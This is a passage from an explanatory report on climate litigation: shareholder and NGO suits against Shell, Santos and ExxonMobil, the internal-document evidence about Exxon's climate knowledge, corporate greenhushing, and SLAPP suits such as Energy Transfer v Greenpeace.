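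But the rule strongly protects directors who make a promise and then plan poorly for it. ClientEarth argued that once the board had chosen net zero as its goal, a court could at least check whether the plan was a reasonable way to get there. The judge replied that carrying out a strategy is as much a commercial decision as choosing one. He found that ClientEarth had not made a case that no reasonable board could have adopted Shell's plan, but he did not find that the plan would work.

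The claim revealed almost nothing because it ended before Shell had to hand over internal documents or any director had to testify. A trial might have shown how far Shell's plan relied on capturing carbon and buying offsets, which ClientEarth complained Shell had not disclosed. To reach trial, ClientEarth would have needed an expert who could show from public information alone that the board was acting unreasonably. The judge said that the proper way for shareholders to express a view of the directors' conduct was a vote at the general meeting, which sends campaigners back to shareholder resolutions.

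### The Santos case

In Australia, a shareholder did get a trial over a company's net-zero plan, by suing over the company's statements. The Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility (ACCR), which buys shares in fossil fuel companies to press for better climate strategies, sued the gas producer Santos in 2021. ACCR alleged that Santos had misled people by saying it had a clear pathway to net zero by 2040, according to Gas Processing News' *Australian gas producer Santos wins court fight over net-zero claims* (2026). ACCR also challenged Santos's references to "clean energy" and "clean" hydrogen.

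On 17 February 2026 the Federal Court dismissed every claim in the case against Santos, which covered an investor presentation, an annual report and a climate report (Turnbull, Button and colleagues, *ACCR v Santos*, 2026). The court read the statements in context and found that they were not misleading (Clifford Chance, *Australian court dismisses Santos greenwashing case*, 2026). The test for a long-term target is whether the company had reasonable grounds for it when it set the target (HopgoodGanim, *Federal Court dismisses greenwashing challenge*).

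As in the TotalEnergies case, the judge did not have to predict whether the company would reach net zero. But this test makes the work behind the target relevant, so a claimant can ask what the company assumed, who checked it and how much was guesswork. ACCR's co-chief executive, Brynn O'Brien, said in Eco-Business' *Santos wins landmark greenwashing case in Australia* that the proceedings had put a "powerful spotlight" on Santos's plans. ACCR lost, so she has an interest in presenting the case as a partial success, but ACCR did get a judgment of about 250 pages on the merits, whereas ClientEarth never got past the permission stage.

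ACCR also says the case helped improve climate reporting in Australia and abroad. That is plausible, but Australia has since made climate reporting mandatory for large companies, so it is hard to tell how much the lawsuit contributed. The ruling may reassure companies that a target with many uncertain steps is lawful if they have documented their reasoning. Monash Lens' *Santos greenwashing case* is more optimistic and predicts that the standard companies must meet will rise over time.

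### The Dutch order to cut emissions

In the Netherlands, people could sue Shell without owning its shares. Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, brought a case with six other organisations and more than 17,000 individuals. They relied on an unwritten standard of care in the Dutch civil code, under which a company can act unlawfully towards the public even if it breaks no specific rule.

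In May 2021 The Hague District Court ordered Shell to cut its net emissions by 45 percent from 2019 levels by the end of 2030. According to the court's summary, *Royal Dutch Shell must reduce CO2 emissions*, Shell had to achieve this result in its own group but only make a significant effort with suppliers and customers. The court used climate science and human rights principles to decide what the standard of care required. It found that Shell was not yet in breach but soon would be, because its policy had many caveats and depended on what the rest of society did. The judges described Shell's ambitions as largely "rather intangible, undefined and non-binding plans for the long-term" (quoted in Pinsent Masons, *Dutch court orders Shell to speed up emissions cuts*).

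On 12 November 2024 the appeal court overturned the order. It agreed that Shell has a legal duty to help prevent dangerous climate change, but it could not determine what percentage cut in emissions that duty required. The 45 percent figure is a global average over all sectors and fuels. If Shell sells gas to a power station that used to burn another company's coal, Shell's emissions rise even though the world's may fall.

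The judges then looked for a figure specific to oil and gas. The experts' estimates of the necessary cuts by 2030 ranged from 28.5 to 51.7 percent for oil and from 30.1 to 50.5 percent for gas. The International Energy Agency had also revised its figures within two years, from 35 to 28 percent for oil and from 18 to 23 percent for gas. The court was unwilling to turn a changing forecast into a legal limit for one company.

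The court's second reason was that an order covering customers' emissions might achieve nothing. About two-thirds of the emissions from the fuels Shell sells come from oil and gas that other companies produced and Shell resold. In 2019 those resold fuels accounted for 708 million of the 1,551 million tonnes of emissions that Shell attributed to its suppliers and customers, so Shell could have cut this total by more than 45 percent just by giving up resale. Lexxion's *Climate Litigation Brief #4/2024* (2024) summarises the court's view that other traders would take over the business and cancel out the effect.

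The court also refused to order Shell to cut emissions from its own operations. Shell planned to halve those emissions between 2016 and 2030 and had cut them by about 31 percent by 2023, so the judges saw no imminent breach.

### What Shell told the Dutch judges

The Dutch case produced the fullest account of Shell's plans, even though Milieudefensie lost the appeal. Much of the information was already in Shell's publications, but the judgment brought it together so that it could be compared. Shell planned to invest around $40 billion in oil and gas production and $10 billion to $15 billion in low-carbon energy from 2023 through 2025. It expected about a quarter of its 2030 production to come from fields that were not producing in 2021.

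Emissions from the fuels that Shell both produced and sold fell by 43 percent between 2019 and 2023, twice as fast as those from the fuels it resold. The Hague Court of Appeal attributed the faster fall to Shell's sale of production assets. When Shell sells an oil field, the field's emissions disappear from Shell's accounts even if the new owner produces just as much oil.

The judges could also ask questions. When they asked why Shell had dropped its 2035 target, it cited changes in government policy, infrastructure and consumer behaviour. Shell had also abandoned an expectation that half its spending would go to low-emission products and services by 2025, and told the judges it had switched to a different measure after feedback from analysts and investors. The answers were short and came through lawyers, but neither the English claim nor the resolutions had required Shell to explain itself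 to a judge.

Shell's climate promises also weakened its defence that it had no control over its customers' emissions. The court replied that Shell had set targets for those emissions itself, so it must have some influence over them.

### The appeal and the second lawsuit

Milieudefensie took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which held a hearing in May 2026. The court will not consider new evidence. Insurance Journal reports that it will assess whether the appeal judges applied the law correctly and explained their factual findings adequately. It could send the case back to an appeal court or put questions to the EU's Court of Justice. Before the court rules, an independent legal adviser must give it an opinion. In *Shell tries to muddy the waters in Climate Case Supreme Court appeal* (2026), Milieudefensie expected the opinion by the end of 2026 and the ruling in the first half of 2027.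 According to Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026), both could come a few months later.

German and French courts have disagreed. In May 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected climate cases against BMW and Mercedes-Benz. Chambers reports that the court did not accept that civil courts have a role in setting such obligations. But according to Milieudefensie, a French court recently rejected TotalEnergies' arguments that it had no influence over emissions from its products and that an order would be ineffective. This case was separate from the one about advertising.

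In April 2026 Milieudefensie sued Shell again. It wants the court to stop Shell from drilling in new oil and gas fields and to order step-by-step emissions cuts between 2030 and 2050. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NGO files lawsuit against Shell over announced plans to expand natural gas* (2026) reports that Shell has an interest in 700 untapped fields. Taylor Wessing's *Will the judgment of the Court of Appeal mark a pivotal shift* (2024) had pointed out that the appeal ruling left room for a case about new investments.

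A ban on new fields would avoid some of the problems that defeated the first order. The court would not have to choose a percentage, and Shell could not comply by giving up resale. Outsiders could also check fairly easily whether Shell was drilling. But the emissions cuts would still need figures, and Shell could argue that other producers would drill if it stopped. Loyens & Loeff's *Background of the Shell litigation* lists that argument among the issues in the pending appeal, so the Supreme Court may decide how much weight judges should give it.

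## Oil companies' internal documents and what they showed about public claims

The English claim against Shell's directors ended before the company had to hand over any internal papers. Outsiders have obtained oil companies' internal papers by other means, and Exxon's are the best known. By the early 1980s, Exxon's scientists were forecasting global warming about as accurately as anyone, but the company's chief executive was still publicly questioning the science thirty years later.

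### How the papers came out

In 2015 Inside Climate News and the Los Angeles Times, drawing on archives and former employees, reported that Exxon had long known about the risks of climate change but denied them in public. The documents included memos and briefings for senior managers from as early as 1977. Journalists who work this way don't need a court's permission and can find documents that are decades old, but they depend on what somebody kept and was willing to share. Of the 32 internal documents that researchers later studied, 30 were written before the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body, published its first report in 1990.

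A legislature can subpoena more recent internal documents. In 2021, Democrats on the House Oversight Committee began investigating ExxonMobil, Chevron, Shell, BP and two trade groups, the American Petroleum Institute and the Chamber of Commerce. Their final report drew on more than 4,500 subpoenaed documents that the public had not seen before, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Holding Big Oil Accountable for Climate Costs*. The documents go back to November 2015, according to *Congressional report reveals how big oil engaged in disinformation* (Li, 2024), so they cover the years of net-zero pledges but not the years when oil companies questioned whether the planet was warming. Such inquiries also depend on elections. Democrats had lost the House by the time the report came out in April 2024, and they finished the work with the Senate Budget Committee, which they still controlled.

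Lawsuits could fill the gap between the two sets of papers, because a court can order a company to search its files from any period that matters to the case. State attorneys general can subpoena documents before a suit is filed, and New York's was sending subpoenas to ExxonMobil years before most of the current suits began. But a company normally asks the judge to dismiss a suit before it discloses anything, and the appeals can take years. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued the oil companies ExxonMobil and Suncor in 2018 and are still waiting for them to disclose documents.

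### Testing the charge of selective quotation

ExxonMobil replied to the 2015 stories that the journalists had relied on "deliberately cherry-picked statements". It put some of the papers on its website and told critics to "read all of these documents and make up your own mind". Two Harvard researchers, Supran and Oreskes (2017), responded with *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, which classified 187 documents instead of picking out the most striking ones. ExxonMobil itself had made public 22 of the 32 internal papers, and nearly all the peer-reviewed ones came from lists it had published in its defence.

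They compared these with 36 "advertorials", paid advertisements written like opinion pieces, that appeared in the New York Times between 1989 and 2004. For each document, they recorded whether it acknowledged that global warming is real and human-caused, expressed doubt, did both or took no position. They treated doubt about whether the planet was warming as reasonable until 1990, and doubt about the human role until 1995, because the IPCC reached its conclusions in those years. One of them classified every document. To check the classifications, both independently classified 36 documents chosen at random, and they agreed on the overall position of 89 percent.

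| Type of document | Number | Acknowledged human-caused warming (of those taking a position) | Doubted that it could be solved at an acceptable cost (of all) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal papers | 32 | 80% | 9% |
| Peer-reviewed publications | 72 | 83% | 3% |
| Other publications | 47 | 66% | 19% |
| Advertorials | 36 | 12% | 64% |

The 80 percent figure for internal papers depends heavily on the allowance for reasonable doubt. Without it, 61 percent of the internal papers that took a position both acknowledged human-caused warming and doubted it, and only 17 percent plainly acknowledged it. A typical 1982 briefing for Exxon's managers said there was "currently no unambiguous scientific evidence that the earth is warming", but estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.3 to 3.1 °C. Exxon's scientists expected warming but were not certain how large it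 would be or when it would show.

The advertorials mostly expressed doubt about human-caused climate change. In 1997, two years after the IPCC had found a discernible human influence on the climate, Mobil wrote, "We still don't know what role man-made greenhouse gases might play."

Exxon and Mobil did not merge until 1999, but Supran and Oreskes treat them as one company throughout. This is a weakness, because the 1982 briefing was Exxon's and the 1997 advertorial was Mobil's, and a company can't be accused of contradicting another company's briefing. But Mobil had its own sources of information. In 1995 it helped write a primer for the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group, and the primer described climate contrarians' arguments as unconvincing.

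The merged company, ExxonMobil, also ran such advertisements. One from 2000, called "Unsettled Science", included a graph of past surface temperatures in the Sargasso Sea, part of the North Atlantic. Lloyd Keigwin, the scientist who produced the data, called this use of them "very misleading", because one patch of ocean does not represent the planet. The next year the IPCC attributed most of the warming of the previous 50 years to human activities, in a report that ExxonMobil's main climate scientist, Haroon Kheshgi, had helped to write.

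ExxonMobil also denied suppressing its research, and pointed to more than 50 peer-reviewed articles by its scientists. Supran and Oreskes agree that the company did not suppress it, but object that few people saw it. Other researchers had cited the typical peer-reviewed paper 21 times, while the advertorials, which cost about $31,000 each in 2016 dollars, reached millions of readers.

The counts can't show whether the company meant to mislead anyone, since one-sided advertising could also come from carelessness. Some of the memos are more direct evidence of intent. Climate research had "great public relations value", according to one from 1978, and by 1988–89 Exxon's communications plan was to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. That plan fits what ExxonMobil told the public after the merger, but it doesn't explain Mobil's earlier advertorials.

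### Scoring Exxon's forecasts

Some of the papers contained graphs of future temperatures, so researchers could check how accurate Exxon's knowledge was. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), found 16 projections in seven internal memos and five peer-reviewed papers, dated from 1977 to 2003. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the projections, usually with academic colleagues, and had taken the other four from outside research.

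The researchers digitised the graphs and compared them with temperatures up to 2019. The projections showed average warming of 0.20 ± 0.04 °C per decade. The average for 18 academic and government projections from roughly the same period was 0.19 °C.

Ten of the 16 projections were statistically consistent with the warming that followed. A projection based on a good climate model can still fail this test if its author misjudged how much fuel people would burn. The researchers therefore also compared the warming with the change in the atmosphere's heat-trapping effect, and 12 of the 16 passed this second test. They summarize the success rate as 63 to 83 percent. The higher figure counts each graph or table once, however many projections it contains, so that 10 of 12 passed the first test.

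They also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its errors with those of a forecast of no change. If the no-change forecast is typically wrong by 0.5 °C and the projection by 0.1 °C, the projection has removed four-fifths of the error and scores 80 percent. A perfect projection scores 100 percent, and one that does worse than assuming no change scores below zero. The company's 16 projections averaged 67 percent, and those from its own scientists' models averaged 72 percent. The academic and government projections averaged 69 percent. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 percent, depending on the scenario.

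Exxon's forecasts agreed with those of outside scientists and had a margin of error of about 21 percent either way, which ruled out zero warming. This is better evidence that people at the company were confident at the time than the forecasts' accuracy in hindsight, which could have been luck. Eleven company documents from 1979 to 1985 also contained estimates of when human-caused warming would become detectable, and the middle estimate was the year 2000, give or take five years. In 1995, the IPCC announced that it had detected a human effect.

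In public, ExxonMobil's chief executives dismissed the kind of climate modeling its own scientists had done. In 1999 Lee Raymond said that projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". In 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, called the models "not competent". These statements show that ExxonMobil told the public less than its own research supported, though they do not prove that either man was lying, since an executive may sincerely distrust his own scientists.

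Supran and Oreskes are not neutral, since both have given expert advice in some of the lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns urging investors to sell oil shares. Supran and colleagues disclose this. But the memos are in public archives, so a critic who suspects Supran and Oreskes of misreading a graph can measure it again.

### What the House inquiry found

The House and Senate Democrats published their report, *Denial, Disinformation, and Doublespeak*, on 30 April 2024. They argued that the oil industry had moved from denying climate change to misleading people about what it was doing to stop it. That accusation is closer to ordinary greenwashing than anything in Exxon's old memos. Three of the examples concern pledges, new technology and gas:

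- BP had publicly supported the Paris Agreement and net zero emissions by 2050. An internal BP document contained the sentence "No one is committed to anything other than to stay in the game", which NRDC's *Unveiling Big Oil's Campaign of Lies* quotes.
- Companies promoted fuel made from algae, and equipment to capture and store carbon dioxide, as solutions to climate change. According to Truthdig's *Congress Shines a Light on Big Oil's Decades-Long Campaign of Climate Denial*, the investigators concluded that companies knew these were neither as green nor as feasible as they had promised.
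- The industry presented natural gas as a climate-friendly "bridge" to cleaner energy. Axios' *Democrats unveil Big Oil report after 3-year investigation* (2024) reports that the investigators contrasted this with what companies acknowledged internally.

ExxonMobil's old complaint about selective quotation is stronger here. Supran and Oreskes classified every document they had, whereas staff from one political party chose passages from thousands of documents to support an accusation in a 66-page report. The BP sentence, for example, is ambiguous on its own. NRDC, which campaigns against fossil fuels, takes "the game" to mean producing oil and gas, and notes that BP later announced it would increase production. But the writer could have been describing BP's policy, complaining about it or talking about the whole industry.

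Private doubts about algae fuel matter if the advertising led people to think the fuel was nearly ready. The doubts alone don't show wrongdoing, because companies often, and reasonably, pay for research they expect to fail. The committees released related documents with the report, so readers can look up some of the context.

Satellite measurements can show that a gas field leaks far more methane than its operator reported, but only internal documents or witnesses can show that a company knew gas was worse for the climate than its advertising suggested.

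### The papers in court

A plaintiff who alleges fraud in American law generally has to show that the defendant knew its statement was false or did not care whether it was true. Massachusetts makes that argument against ExxonMobil in a complaint that alleges "long-standing internal scientific knowledge" of climate change and "public deception campaigns" that misrepresented it. The National Law Review's *Joint Democratic Staff Report Fuels New Climate Change Accusations Against Big Oil* (2024) predicted that the House report would encourage more such claims.

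However, the documents can't prove that the public was fooled. In New York City's suit over recent advertising, the judges thought that consumers already knew petrol causes climate change, and Exxon's internal memos could not have rebutted that. Plaintiffs seeking compensation for floods or fires also have to link the deception to the damage. They usually argue that people would have burned less fuel if the companies had been honest, which is plausible but hard to quantify.

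Boulder's suit may determine whether most of these suits can continue. The city and county want ExxonMobil and Suncor to pay for local harm from climate change, under state laws on nuisance and trespass. The companies argue that only federal law can govern emissions that cross state borders. The Colorado Supreme Court let the case proceed, and in February 2026 the US Supreme Court agreed to review that decision. In its order in *Suncor Energy, Inc. v. Commissioners of Boulder County* (2026), the Court also asked both sides to address whether it had jurisdiction to hear the case so early. More than two dozen similar claims could depend on the ruling, according to *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026).

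"This case is not about emissions," Boulder's lawyer, Kevin Russell, told the justices at the hearing on 5 October. "It's about deception and about producers." Drugmand (2026), in *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court*, reports that much of the questioning still treated the case as a pollution dispute. Justice Brett Kavanaugh suggested that Boulder faced a "wall of precedents" against state involvement in pollution from elsewhere. Justice Elena Kagan compared the deception claims to litigation against tobacco and opioid manufacturers, but also suggested that Boulder's theory seemed to hold the companies responsible for excessive emissions.

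Boulder's argument is only partly convincing. The deception claims concern what the companies said, but Boulder seeks compensation for damage that emissions caused, so a court would still have to consider the emissions. Columbia Law School's *Supreme Court Agrees to Hear Fossil Fuel Companies' Appeal* (2026) notes that Boulder also argues claims based on deception would survive even if the Court reversed the Colorado ruling.

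Only eight justices heard the case, because Samuel Alito, who owns shares in the oil company ConocoPhillips, did not take part. Alejandro Camacho, a law professor at UCLA, told Drugmand that the Court could plausibly split 4–4 or dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction. Either result would leave the Colorado ruling in place and let Boulder continue its lawsuit. In *Climate Change and State Authority*, the law firm Beveridge & Diamond expects a decision before July 2027. Republicans in Congress have introduced bills to protect fossil fuel companies from such suits.

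If Boulder wins, its case could move to discovery, when each side must disclose relevant documents. Boulder's lawyers could then ask ExxonMobil for documents from the late 1990s and early 2000s. Most of the advertorials that questioned climate science ran in those years, but few internal documents from that period have become public.

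## How companies respond: saying less and suing critics

ExxonMobil answered the stories about its climate research by publishing some of the papers and telling critics to read them. Companies can also respond to scrutiny by not talking about the environment anymore, which leaves critics with no claim to check, or by suing them.

Greenhushing means saying less in public about environmental goals or results in order to avoid scrutiny. The term covers both companies that hide a missed target and companies that meet a target but keep quiet about it.

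### Why companies drop true claims too

Consumer law punishes a company for a misleading green claim but seldom for making no claim. Even an honest company can't be certain that a court will accept its evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a true claim about a detergent would add €1 million to profits. The company's lawyers estimate a 5 percent chance that a court would find the evidence inadequate, which would cost €30 million in fines, legal fees and lost sales. The expected cost of €1.5 million is more than the claim would earn, so the company drops it.

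A false claim with a 50 percent chance of losing in court has an expected cost of €15 million, so the same law deters it. If regulators explained clearly what evidence they would accept, the true claim's chance of losing might fall to 1 percent and its expected cost to €300,000. The company would then make the true claim and still avoid the false one. Smaller fines would also bring back true claims, but they would encourage companies to make false ones they did not expect anyone to challenge.

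Silence can also hurt a company's reputation. In a 2025 survey by the public relations firm Edelman, 53 percent of consumers took a brand's silence about its environmental work as a sign that it was doing nothing (cited in Realpe Iregui, 2026, *Solo 8% de empresas redujo compromisos ambientales pese al temor al ‘greenwashing’*).

### What the surveys measured

The best-known figures on greenhushing come from South Pole, the company that brought the Kariba credits to market. Nearly a quarter of the more than 1,200 companies it surveyed in 12 countries in 2022 did not plan to publicise their science-based targets (emissions targets in line with the Paris Agreement). In a second survey of about 1,400 companies, published in January 2024, 58 percent said they were cutting back on climate communication.

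These figures are weak evidence about business in general, because South Pole surveyed companies that already took an interest in climate policy. It also relied on what the companies reported instead of counting their announcements, so a company that went from ten press releases to eight could truthfully say it was cutting back. South Pole sells carbon credits and climate advice, so it loses business when customers decide that climate claims are too risky. It was also under heavy criticism itself by the time of the second survey.

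An older study used a better method on a much smaller sample. Three tourism researchers, Xavier Font, Islam Elgammal and Ian Lamond, compared the sustainability audits of 31 small businesses in England's Peak District with the businesses' websites. The websites mentioned only 30 percent of the measures in the audits. The researchers linked this silence to what owners thought guests wanted to hear on holiday. They published the study in 2017, before most of the current rules on green claims existed, so fear of regulators is not the only reason businesses keep quiet.

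Large companies have mostly kept their targets. In November 2026, EHS Today's *Net Zero Commitments Continue* (2026) reported that 64 percent of the listed companies in one tracking project had net zero targets, about the same share as in 2025. Leading American companies also kept publishing sustainability reports, according to Sustainability Online's *Top US companies maintain sustainability reporting despite regulatory and political shifts* (2026). These findings are consistent with South Pole's surveys, because a company can keep a target in its annual report but stop advertising it.

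Companies seem to be quieter about bad results than about targets. BusinessGreen's *Study* (2026) reports that almost all the companies studied by WBCSD, a business group, set sustainability targets, but fewer than half explained poor performance. Some may have stayed silent out of embarrassment rather than fear of being sued.

### The Canadian test

Canada is the clearest case of a law leading companies to say less. In June 2024, Parliament amended the Competition Act to make companies prove their green claims. They needed an "adequate and proper test" for claims about a product's environmental benefits, and evidence that followed an "internationally recognized methodology" for claims about the business itself, such as a plan to reach net zero. The penalty could reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue.

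The Pathways Alliance, a group of six companies that produce most of the oil from Canada's oil sands, had been advertising its plan to reach net zero emissions from production. The plan relied largely on capturing carbon dioxide and storing it underground. Just before the law took effect, the group removed nearly everything from its website and social media accounts. It said it still believed its statements were accurate but did not know how the authorities would apply the law.

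Given the timing, the law almost certainly caused the removal. It is much less clear whether the public lost accurate information or advertising that the alliance could not support. The Competition Bureau, which enforces the act, was already investigating the alliance's advertising after a complaint by Greenpeace Canada, so the alliance had more reason to worry than most companies. But the alliance was right to complain about uncertainty. The act did not specify which methodologies counted, and the bureau did not publish final guidance until June 2025, about a year after the law took effect.

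In April 2025 Royal Bank of Canada dropped a target of C$500 billion in sustainable finance and declined to publish a figure comparing its funding of low-carbon energy and fossil fuels. It cited the new law in both cases. New York City's pension funds had pressed the bank to disclose the comparison, so the bank was withholding information that investors had asked for.

In its November 2025 budget, the government said parts of the law were creating uncertainty for investors and leading some companies to slow or reverse their environmental efforts. The later amendment removed the phrase about internationally recognized methodology and the right of private groups to take these cases to the Competition Tribunal. Companies still need adequate evidence for their claims.

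Removing the phrase may not make the law much clearer, since "adequate and proper" evidence is also open to dispute. Ending private cases probably matters more to companies. Only the bureau can now bring a case under these rules, so it is safer to publish a claim, whether true or false.

### Greenwashing law or political backlash?

Companies also say less because of a political campaign against ESG, especially in the United States. Republican-led states have withdrawn money from asset managers they accuse of boycotting fossil fuels. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that the three had conspired to reduce coal production.

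A greenwashing suit alleges that a company did less for the environment than it said, while the states in this campaign alleged that the asset managers had done too much. Good evidence of what a company did for the environment therefore protects it from the first accusation but helps to prove the second. A company afraid of greenwashing suits should remove vague slogans and keep the claims it can support, whereas one afraid of the backlash should avoid the subject, particularly the term "ESG".

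American companies have been saying less about ESG. According to the data firm FactSet, about 155 companies in the S&P 500 share index mentioned "ESG" on their calls with investors in late 2021, but only about 30 did in early 2024. The SEC fined several firms over ESG claims in those years, so fear of regulators may explain part of the fall. But companies with sound claims had no need to stop using the term for that reason, so the backlash against ESG is probably the larger cause.

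Meisel (2026), in *The Era of Climate Hushing is Coming to an End. What's Next?*, also blames the backlash for companies' silence, and predicts that they will regret it after the Democrats' midterm victories. Meisel founded Clean Creatives, which campaigns against advertising for fossil fuel companies and has a reason to play down any harm done by greenwashing suits. Those suits may explain more of the silence in Canada and Europe, where the rules on green claims became much stricter.

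Silence also makes a company's conduct harder to judge. The Irish Times' *Sustainability chiefs may be far from extinct, but their decline still matters* (2026) treats the move towards greenhushing as a sign that companies were never firmly committed. Link's *Greenhushing* (2026) argues that silence need not mean inaction. Either could be true of a particular company. When a company says nothing, consumer groups have no advertisement to challenge, though satellites can still measure the methane from its wells.

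### How a lawsuit can silence a critic

A SLAPP, or strategic lawsuit against public participation, is a suit whose main effect is to burden or silence a critic. George Pring and Penelope Canan, professors at the University of Denver, coined the term in the 1980s. Companies that bring these suits usually claim defamation, though they can also allege conspiracy or interference with their business.

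A company can discourage criticism by suing, even if it loses. The critic must hire lawyers, search old files, and prepare staff to testify, often for years. In American courts each side normally pays its own lawyers, so even a critic who wins can end up much poorer. A demand for hundreds of millions of dollars also makes it risky to ignore the suit or defend it cheaply. Other critics who see this may decide not to publish.

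A company that sues a critic may have a genuine complaint. Seele and Gatti use the term "false greenwashing" for cases where the accusers are wrong, and companies need some remedy in those cases. Defending a suit costs the critic the same whether or not the suit has merit, so the cost alone can't show that it is abusive.

### Energy Transfer and Greenpeace

The largest recent case was about protests against an oil pipeline, not a greenwashing accusation. Energy Transfer built the Dakota Access Pipeline, which runs nearly 2,000 kilometres from North Dakota to Illinois and crosses the Missouri River near the Standing Rock Sioux reservation. The tribe feared for its water supply and burial grounds. In 2016 and 2017, thousands of people protested near the route, sometimes violently.

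Energy Transfer sued Greenpeace International, two American Greenpeace organisations and others in August 2017 under a federal law against racketeering. A federal judge dismissed the case in February 2019. A week later the company sued in a North Dakota state court, alleging defamation, conspiracy and other wrongs.

In March 2025, after a trial of more than three weeks, a jury ordered the three Greenpeace organisations to pay about $667 million. It found that Greenpeace had incited illegal acts and published false statements that damaged the company's reputation. Judge James Gion later cut the total to $345 million. Dubensky (2025) reports that some of the damages had no legal basis, counted the same harm twice or exceeded the legal limit on punitive damages.

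Greenpeace asked for a new trial, arguing that the jurors were biased because their county had lived through the protests and depended on the energy industry. Gion refused on 2 November 2026, noting that every juror had sworn to be impartial, according to KFGO's *Judge denies Greenpeace request for new Dakota Access Pipeline trial* (2026). Greenpeace is now appealing to the North Dakota Supreme Court. Kiowa County Press reports that Energy Transfer had earlier said it would ask the same court to restore the full award.

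Energy Transfer denies that the case is a SLAPP. Its chief executive said in 2017 that protesters had burned equipment worth millions of dollars and delayed the project by about 90 days. The company also said Greenpeace had spread falsehoods, including that the pipeline crossed tribal land and that the company had not consulted the tribe. A unanimous jury largely agreed with the company. Unless an appeal court reverses the verdict, it is hard to call the whole suit baseless.

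A committee of lawyers and scholars who watched all 18 days of the trial called it fundamentally unfair, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *SLAPP lawsuit violated Greenpeace’s rights to a fair trial, lawyers say* (2026). The committee was not neutral, since one member, Steven Donziger, had spent years fighting the oil company Chevron in court. The judge's reduction of the damages is better evidence that the jury awarded too much.

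Greenpeace International's part in the case is more worrying for other campaign groups. It says all it did was join more than 500 other organisations in signing an open letter that asked banks to pause their loans to the project. The jury held it liable for defamation, conspiracy and interfering with the company's business, and its share of the reduced award is about $64 million. Groups that sign such letters may now wonder whether a court could treat them as conspirators.

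The litigation burdened the defendants long before the verdict. Amsterdam District Court's *Interlocutory judgment of 3 June 2026* (2026) records Greenpeace International's claims that its managers spent much of their time on the case and that it had frozen hiring because of the expense. The Dutch judges have not yet fully tested these claims. But the racketeering case alone lasted 18 months before it failed, and the defendants had to fight it.

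### Anti-SLAPP laws in the United States

More than 30 American states have anti-SLAPP laws. These typically let a defendant ask the judge to dismiss a weak claim over public speech before the expensive exchange of documents begins. If the judge agrees, the company that sued must usually pay the defendant's legal fees. North Dakota has no such law, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *Greenpeace Anti-SLAPP Suit Blocked by International Antisuit Injunction* notes.

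Even a good anti-SLAPP law may not end a case quickly. Resolute Forest Products, a Canadian logging company, sued Greenpeace in 2016 over its campaign against the company's forestry. A federal judge in California dismissed most of the case in 2019 and later ordered Resolute to pay about $816,000 in legal costs. Greenpeace still had to defend against the remaining claims until 2023, when it won.

These laws also protect only speech, so a company that sues for trespass or property damage as well can continue its case even if the judge dismisses the claims about speech. An anti-SLAPP law in North Dakota might therefore have narrowed Energy Transfer's case without ending it. The US has no general federal anti-SLAPP law, and federal courts disagree about whether to apply the states' laws, so a company may be able to avoid them by choosing where to sue.

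### The Dutch countersuit and the EU directive

Greenpeace International, which is based in Amsterdam, sued Energy Transfer there in February 2025, shortly before the American trial. It wants compensation for the cost of both American suits and a declaration that they were abusive. It relied partly on the EU's anti-SLAPP directive, which came into force in May 2024.

The directive requires courts to dismiss manifestly unfounded claims early and lets them make an abusive claimant pay the critic's costs. It also covers suits brought outside the EU. European courts must be able to refuse to enforce foreign judgments from abusive proceedings (Article 16), and the critic can seek compensation in a court at home (Article 17).

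On 3 June 2026 the Amsterdam court ruled that the directive did not apply, because Energy Transfer had filed its suits in 2017 and 2019. It accepted the case under ordinary Dutch law instead, because the judges found it plausible that Greenpeace International had been forced to take staff off its environmental work in the Netherlands. Financial loss there was not enough on its own to give the court jurisdiction.

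The legal scholars van Houtert and Pasqua (2026) object in *Dutch Court Establishes Jurisdiction in the Greenpeace Anti-SLAPP Case* that nothing in the directive's text excludes suits that began before 2024. They argue that the court's reading leaves critics unprotected in the long-running cases that wear them down. This gap will matter less as old suits end.

Governments had until 7 May 2026 to put the directive into effect, and the Dutch bill was still before parliament when the Amsterdam court ruled. Other gaps will last longer. The directive covers only cases with a cross-border element, so protection in a purely national suit depends on national law. It also limits early dismissal to manifestly unfounded claims, so a company with an arguable case can still put a critic through years of litigation.

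In May 2026, at Energy Transfer's request, the North Dakota Supreme Court ordered Gion to restrict the Dutch case, and he did so in August. North Dakota District Court's *Order and Anti-Suit Injunction* (2026) forbids Greenpeace International to pursue any claim that requires a finding that the North Dakota case lacked legal foundation. It also bars compensation that would offset the verdict. Greenpeace International may still sue over the failed racketeering case and what the company said about it outside court.

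National Law Review presents the Dutch suit as an attempt to sidestep the American judgment. This is partly right, because Greenpeace International wants compensation for a case it lost. But Transnational Litigation Blog points out that the Dutch judges would probably consider the verdict anyway. A well-founded claim is not abusive under the directive's principles. The order effectively lets an American court decide which arguments a Dutch court may hear.

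### Exxon and its shareholders

In 2024, Exxon sued two investors, Follow This and the American investment firm Arjuna Capital, over a shareholder vote, not defamation. They had proposed a resolution asking Exxon to cut emissions faster, including those from its customers' use of its fuel. Companies usually go to the SEC's staff first, which is cheaper, but Exxon went straight to a federal court in Texas.

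Exxon had a respectable legal argument. Under SEC rules, a company could leave out a resolution if shareholders had voted on much the same thing twice in recent years and support was below 15 percent in the latest vote. Exxon said similar proposals had won about 27 percent of the vote in 2022 and 11 percent in 2023. It also accused the investors of abusing the process by buying small stakes to promote an agenda that would harm its business.

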